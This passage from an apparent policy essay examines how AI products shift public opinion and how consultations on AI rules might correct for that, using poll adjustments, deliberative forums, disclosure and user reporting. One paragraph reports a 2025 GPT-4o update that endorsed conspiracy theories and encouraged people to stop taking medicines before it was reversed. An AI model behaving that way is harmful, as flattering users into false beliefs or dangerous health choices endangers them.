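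People who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find. By October 2023, about six in ten participants in each of the forum's four countries had used ChatGPT or something similar. People who still avoid chatbots may dislike them, and may react to a free subscription differently than keen early users did. An experiment on individuals also does not measure influence that spreads through a community, since both halves of the sample live among the same users.

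A government could measure some of that wider influence if it introduced a product town by town. If it were bringing AI tutors into schools, for example, it could start in randomly chosen towns and survey residents, including those without children, both there and in the towns still waiting. The comparison would miss influence that spreads through national news, which reaches every town from the start, and it would end when the last town got its tutors.

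### Adjusting a poll

Suppose pollsters ask 1,000 people about a rule that would restrict a chatbot. Forty per cent of the 600 users (240 people) and 60 per cent of the 400 non-users (also 240) support the rule. Total support is 48 per cent, short of a majority.

Now suppose experiments show that using the chatbot lowers support by 8 percentage points. Without that effect, 48 per cent of the users would have supported the rule, or 288 people. Adding the 240 non-users gives 528, so the adjusted total is 52.8 per cent. In general, if use lowers support by *e* points, the adjusted total in per cent is

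48 + 0.6*e*,

because users make up 60 per cent of the sample.

| Assumed effect of use (points) | Adjusted support (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 52.8 |
| 14 | 56.4 |
| 20 | 60.0 |

Experiments rarely measure the effect exactly. If it is between 2 and 14 points, the adjusted total is between 49.2 and 56.4 per cent. The rule has a majority only if the effect exceeds about 3.3 points, so we can't tell from this range whether most people would have supported it. A poll of 1,000 people also has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

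The last row shows the result of skipping the experiments and treating the whole 20-point gap between users and non-users as an effect of use. The adjusted total would then be 60 per cent, which is wrong if the true effect is 8 points. The other 12 points come from selection, because people who already disliked the rule were keener to use the chatbot.

Even an accurate experiment leaves three difficulties. First, non-users may have changed too, just as people who don't drive seem to have come to make allowances for cars. If living among chatbot users has lowered everyone's support by 4 points, beyond the effect of using one, then support in a public without the chatbot would be 56.8 per cent. The lottery could not detect that drop, because it would be the same in both halves.

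Removing a cause may also fail to bring earlier views back. The 52.8 per cent figure describes a public that never used the chatbot, which may differ from one that used it and stopped. On X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not. An experiment that takes the chatbot away from users might therefore show no effect and leave the total at 48 per cent, while one that gives it to non-users might show an 8-point effect and raise the total to 52.8. The regulator has to choose the comparison that fits its question before seeing the results.

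The adjustment is also wrong to the extent that users have learned something true. If 5 of the 8 points come from users discovering that the rule would block a feature that warns about dangerous combinations of medicines, the regulator should correct for only 3 points. That puts support at 49.8 per cent, again short of a majority. The regulator could estimate this share by telling some non-users about the feature without giving them the chatbot. If their support falls by 5 points, information could account for that much of the effect.

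A regulator who publishes only the 52.8 per cent figure hides all these choices. Publishing it with the unadjusted 48 per cent, the range and the assumptions would at least let opponents dispute those choices.

### Who pays for the questions

A company that sponsors a consultation on its own product can influence the result by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them, even without altering the answers. Meta, for example, chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users.

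Landemore and Tang describe a similar problem with safety testing in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the labs engage them and define the thresholds they judge against. They propose a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments. People who distrust a company have the same reason to doubt its surveys, even if the company ran them honestly.

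Splitting the cost among several sponsors is one way to weaken the influence of any single sponsor. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as partners, and outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefings for balance and accuracy. Six companies are unlikely to agree on a question that favours only one of them, but all six could gain from a public that is comfortable with AI agents, much as rival makers of petrol cars all gain from opposition to fuel taxes.

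Organisers can also take their questions from a source outside the industry. For a poll in October 2025, the Stanford lab used the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. Legislators had already decided that these proposals mattered, so no company had to choose them. The Colorado group was small, though. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

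Independence from industry does not guarantee a good sample either. In September 2025 Sitra, a Finnish public fund, invited people to write and discuss rules for AI online. According to its *Summary*, Sitra wanted several thousand participants from a broad range of backgrounds but did not aim for a group that perfectly represented the population. An open invitation can attract people with strong views about AI, whoever pays for it.

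Public sponsors also have interests. A government that has just bought an AI system for its benefits office would like people to approve of it. An organiser could have the sponsor and its critics each write a version of the questionnaire, give each version to a random half of the sample, and publish both results. If support is 58 per cent on one version and 41 per cent on the other, readers will know that whether a majority supports the system depends on the wording.

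### What people conclude after deliberation

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* presents deliberative polling as a way to show what the whole public would think under good conditions. People who hear both sides and question experts may notice an influence they had absorbed without thinking. In the polls held on AI so far, opinions have moved, usually towards more approval of AI, but with conditions.

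In *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen describes a five-hour online event in Norway with 207 participants drawn at random from the national population register. Some discussed AI, while a control group discussed carbon capture and storage. The AI group considered whether the government should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting, and which prisoners to parole.

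On a scale from 1 to 7, support for AI rose 0.85 to 1.0 points more in the AI group than in the control group. On parole, the AI group's average rose from 3.6 (mild opposition) to 4.5 (mild support), while the control group's barely changed. Participants also said they knew more about AI afterwards. They may have learned something, but people's ratings of their own knowledge are weak evidence of learning, as the American survey of daily AI users showed.

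Meta's 2023 forum was larger. In all four countries, more participants said after the weekend's discussions that AI had a positive impact.

| Country | AI has a positive impact: before (%) | After (%) | Had used a chatbot: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | 64.2 | 73.6 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 71.3 |

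The last two columns bear on whether deliberation can remove a technology's influence. Apparently, 7 to 12 per cent of participants first tried a chatbot between the two surveys, so the consultation increased exposure to the product they were judging. Chang and colleagues also found that differences between users and non-users generally narrowed. The two groups may have persuaded each other, or some non-users may have become users.

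The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34 to 50 per cent in the United States and from 40 to 60 per cent in Germany. Compared with controls, participants' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.6 points out of 10 in the United States and 1.1 in Brazil. But when the proposal required chatbots to inform users and let them delete their history, support rose by 0.5 points in the United States and 1.0 in Spain. If participants had simply come to like AI more, their support would probably have moved the same way on both proposals.

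Most opinions changed little. Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, more than the roughly seven expected by chance alone.

Participants in later forums have expressed similar conditional support. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, takes it as established that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI, and examines which groups change most.

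### Does the briefing decide the outcome?

A sceptic can read these results as evidence that briefings about AI persuade people to accept it. The organisers select the facts, invite the experts and write the proposals. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in a deliberative poll still choose from a limited set of options, and that the result describes a hypothetical public rather than the real one. The 2023 agenda concerned how chatbots should treat their users, so a participant who thought companies should not have released chatbots at all had little chance to say so.

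An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefings, which included arguments for and against each proposal. Vetting protects participants against obvious slant, but a committee can overlook an assumption that its members share. The Norwegian control group is a better safeguard in one respect, because its members also spent five hours in an online event with briefings and experts. Taking part in such an event therefore cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. But the design cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the other participants.

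Organisers could test how much a briefing sways participants by giving some groups one written by the industry's critics and others one written by its supporters. If both sets of groups reached similar conclusions, the briefing would matter less than sceptics fear. If their conclusions differed widely, the organisers would have a measure of the briefing's influence to report with the result.

Self-selection is a separate problem. YouGov, the polling firm that recruited for Meta's forum, interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 1,545 took part. Norwegian researchers selected 24,001 people and ended up with 207 participants. Sixty-one per cent of the Norwegian participants had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone selected. Chang and colleagues weighted their results by characteristics such as age, gender and education and concluded that the results apply to each country's whole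 population. But weighting cannot correct for any difference in interest in AI between participants and other people of the same age and education. Before the forum, German participants were less willing than the controls to let chatbots use their online activity, with average ratings of 4.0 and 5.0 respectively.

Deliberation is therefore a good way to learn which reasons and conditions matter to people who have thought about a rule, but it is a less reliable way to learn what the public would have thought without AI.

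### Disclosing AI's part in the procedure

Public bodies already use AI to run consultations. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a review of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing large numbers of comments, answering participants' questions and translating.

Disclosure means telling participants and readers which model the organisers used, who made it and what it did. It works best if the organisers also publish the original comments, with names removed. A newspaper or campaign group can then summarise a few hundred of them by hand and check whether the model left out a minority's complaint. Nobody can check this if the model interviewed people and the organisers kept only its summaries.

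Telling people that AI will run a discussion may put sceptics off taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports this effect in a German experiment, where people also expected AI-run discussions to be of lower quality. Hiding the AI would keep some sceptics in the sample but would deceive them. Organisers could instead offer a human moderator to anyone who asks for one, and compare the results with those from the AI-run discussions.

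Disclosure does less to protect the participants themselves. Warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. If organisers suspect a tool could sway people, they should remove it from the step where people form their answers and use it only for translation or sorting.

### Answers that people did not write

A program can complete an online survey and collect the payment, which adds a respondent who does not exist. A real participant can also ask a chatbot to write an answer, which may replace their opinion with the chatbot's or may only improve the grammar.

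Fully automated answers still seem rare on most survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a 2026 study in which fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were likely to have come from a machine. Among 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16 per cent. Those suspected machine responses were of poor quality, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI chatbots. When the researchers had AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on almost every measure of quality, so checks for careless answers will not catch them.

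Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, declined to join the project. He noted that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and said outsiders could not verify the result because the company had not released the tool.

Using a language model for help with wording is much more common. NORC, an American research organisation, cites a study in which 34 per cent of people who regularly take online surveys said they had used one to help answer open-ended questions. This matters most for consultations that ask people to describe in their own words how AI should behave.

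Organisers can screen answers for signs of automation, but strict screening also removes real people. Prolific's tool wrongly flagged none of 124 surveys completed by humans, but with a test of that size, its true error rate could still be about 2 per cent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses come from machines, and the tool catches them all but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 from people. It would reject 198 genuine responses along with the 100 automated ones, so two thirds of the rejected responses would be genuine. If the people removed were mostly second-language speakers who write in a formal style, the screening would introduce a new bias.

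A safer approach is to recruit participants through population registers or existing panels, where organisers know who they are, and to interview some of them by telephone or in person. If the interviews and online answers disagree, organisers have reason to investigate, although people also answer differently when talking to someone. Interviews cost more, which limits the sample size.

### Rules that expire

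A consultation result can become outdated within a few years. Stanford's forums asked about chatbots in 2023, AI agents in 2025 and wearable devices, such as smart glasses, in 2026. Revel and Pénigaud think that any picture of what the public wants is provisional and that people should question it periodically. Giving a rule an expiry date forces this review. For example, the rule might lapse after three years unless legislators renew it following a new consultation.

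By then, however, the product has had three more years to change people. In the earlier example of an invented product, a restriction had 54 per cent support when a fifth of the public used the product, and support fell by 3 points for every further tenth of the public who used it. If two fifths use it after three years, support is 48 per cent and the restriction lapses. The company would then have an incentive to distribute the product as widely as possible before the vote, perhaps by giving it away.

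The choice of what expires therefore matters when opinion is closely divided. Supporters of a restriction need a majority to keep it if the restriction expires, whereas defenders of the product need the majority if permission to sell it expires. Legislators could reduce the advantage by requiring the second consultation to report the original baseline and any experimental evidence on why opinion changed. They could also time the review to follow a safety study, so that voters have new facts as well as three more years of habit.

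### Reports from users

Consultations ask people about problems the organisers have thought of, but reports from users can reveal others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for collecting such reports. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience, an administrator would look for patterns across the reports, and a strong enough pattern would lead to action. The paper compares this with the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, in which unusually frequent reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after Covid-19 vaccination prompted further investigation.

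In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but complaints led it to reverse the update within about a week. Users had posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. The problem affected many people and made for striking posts, but Dai and colleagues argue that less dramatic failures, or those that affect only a small group, are unlikely to spread on social media in the same way. They propose a public reporting system for AI and know of none like it in mainstream use.

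A scheme concerned with changing values cannot rely on user reports alone, because people complain only about what still seems wrong to them. If everyone gradually accepts that chatbots store private conversations, complaints will stop even though the practice continues. Reports could fall because the company fixed the problem, users adapted or dissatisfied users left. Administrators would have to examine the system itself to find out which.

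Reports can still show that people are using a product in unexpected ways. Dai and colleagues cite research on a ChatGPT forum, where posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers could not tell how common this use was or what had caused the increase, but they concluded that someone could have spotted the pattern almost as it happened. Organisers who noticed it could have added questions about chatbot companionship to their surveys while many people had still not experienced it.

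### Limits that no poll can lift

Some rules may be too important to depend on a consultation. A scheme could let the public decide how a chatbot should talk about politics, but not whether it may help someone stalk a former partner. The ban on helping stalkers would then hold even if years of exposure to chatbots made most people tolerant of stalking.

Participants in Meta's forum seem to have wanted limits of this kind. In the survey before the discussions, they rated two versions of a proposal for chatbots to draw on the perspectives of national organisations. The first included organisations whatever their records on human rights, and the second excluded perspectives that were inconsistent with fundamental rights or marginalised some groups. Germans gave the first version 4.2 out of 10 and the second 6.6. Americans gave them 5.1 and 6.3, but Brazilians rated them almost equally, at 6.2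 each. If a limit required majority support in every country, it might not survive. Without that requirement, someone other than the public would have to justify the limit.

A value-elicitation scheme could start from Nelson's list of widely shared values, which includes free speech, physical safety, equal access to civil rights, and the protection of minority interests. Laws can turn such values into specific bans. In 2025, for example, Congress banned the distribution of sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

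Fixed limits can preserve mistakes, as a permanent ban on the contraceptive pill in the 1960s would have done. Basing the limits on a survey does not prevent this, because earlier technologies and authorities have already influenced the people who answer it. The danger is smaller if the limits are few and concern serious harm to other people. Some limits could also protect the consultation, for example by banning secret funding or preventing a company's chatbot from interviewing people about that company.

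A fixed limit need not be permanent. A country could require two successive parliaments, with an election between them, to approve any change to it. An ordinary poll could not remove the limit, but people who came to think it was wrong could try to persuade others to change it.

### Which measures each view would accept

Supporters of all three views could accept independent question-writers, disclosure of AI use and checks for machine-written answers. On the present-opinion view, these measures make a poll more accurate; on the discounting view, they reduce an interested party's influence; and on the formation view, they improve the conditions in which people decide. All three groups should also be able to accept user reports, since these provide evidence without determining what the rules should be.

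They disagree about the adjusted poll. People who would follow present opinion might find the baseline and the experiments interesting, but they would count the 48 per cent and reject the rule. They would favour deliberation to inform voters, provided that a few hundred participants did not overrule everyone else. They would also welcome expiry dates, which let the current public replace an earlier public's decisions. Like Waldron, they could accept fixed limits that protect minorities or equal votes, but not a long list of policies that the majority cannot change.

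Defenders of discounting need baselines, panels and randomised trials the most, because without them they cannot tell how much to discount. They could treat 52.8 per cent as the better estimate of public support, after allowing for anything true that users had learned. They should be wary of expiry dates, since the company may have shaped more opinion by the time of each new vote. Fixed limits appeal to them because a company cannot weaken such limits by persuading the public.

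On the formation view, neither 48 nor 52.8 per cent is the public's real opinion. Its supporters would use the experiments to learn how the chatbot changes people, and might then require the chatbot's maker to stop a particular practice. They would tell users and non-users the results, let them discuss the rule with balanced information, and poll them again before deciding. If the second poll still showed 48 per cent, they would have to accept it or explain what was still wrong with the process.
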